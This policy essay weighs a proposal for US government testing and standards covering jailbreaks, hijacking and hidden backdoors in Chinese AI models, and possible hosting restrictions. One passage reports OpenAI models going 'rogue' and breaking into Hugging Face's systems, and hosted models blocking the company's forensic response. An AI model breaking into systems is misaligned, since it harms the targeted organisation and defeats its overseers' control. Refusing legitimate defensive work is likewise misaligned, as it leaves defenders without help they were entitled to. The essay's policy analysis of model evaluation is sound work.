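Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes a larger role for these tests. The government would test Chinese models promptly and publish the results. NIST would then work with American developers on a standard covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological bias. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt it voluntarily, and federal purchasing rules would follow. The article cites as a precedent a NIST guideline on protecting sensitive information, which began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts.

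The results could later justify restrictions. The Commerce Department could use its powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. Just Security opposes an immediate ban because nobody can recall weights already downloaded and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI.

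Such a standard would fill a gap. According to the article, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves that to the customer. Few customers could run a hijacking test themselves. Test results could also be published faster. According to the same article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

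The proposal would protect buyers better than it would protect against attackers. For someone who self-hosts, capability matters far more than jailbreak resistance, yet the article does not list hacking ability among the things to measure. A model could pass every listed test and still be an excellent tool for a criminal who removed its refusals. Calling such a model "safe", as the article proposes, would mislead people about this risk.

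A fixed standard would also give developers a strong reason to train for the test, so its attacks and questions would have to keep changing. The article says no Chinese model would come close to passing, but a strict threshold applied equally to everyone would exclude some American products too, which might be awkward for the standard's supporters. Grok 4.5, an American closed model, was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests.

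Restrictions could also hurt defenders. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that after hosted models blocked its forensic work, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the break-in by OpenAI's models. A rule against hosting Chinese models might have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, depending on whether the rule covered a company running a model for its own use.

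Nvidia argues more generally that defenders respond more slowly when they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own systems. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues on the other side that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. Both points can be true of the same model. American open-weight models could replace some of the Chinese ones that defenders use, but only if they were good enough at security work and did not refuse it.

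Even a rule that allowed private use could affect defenders unevenly. A large company could still download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers, but a hospital or small business without that hardware would lose the hosted version, and attackers who already had the weights would keep them.
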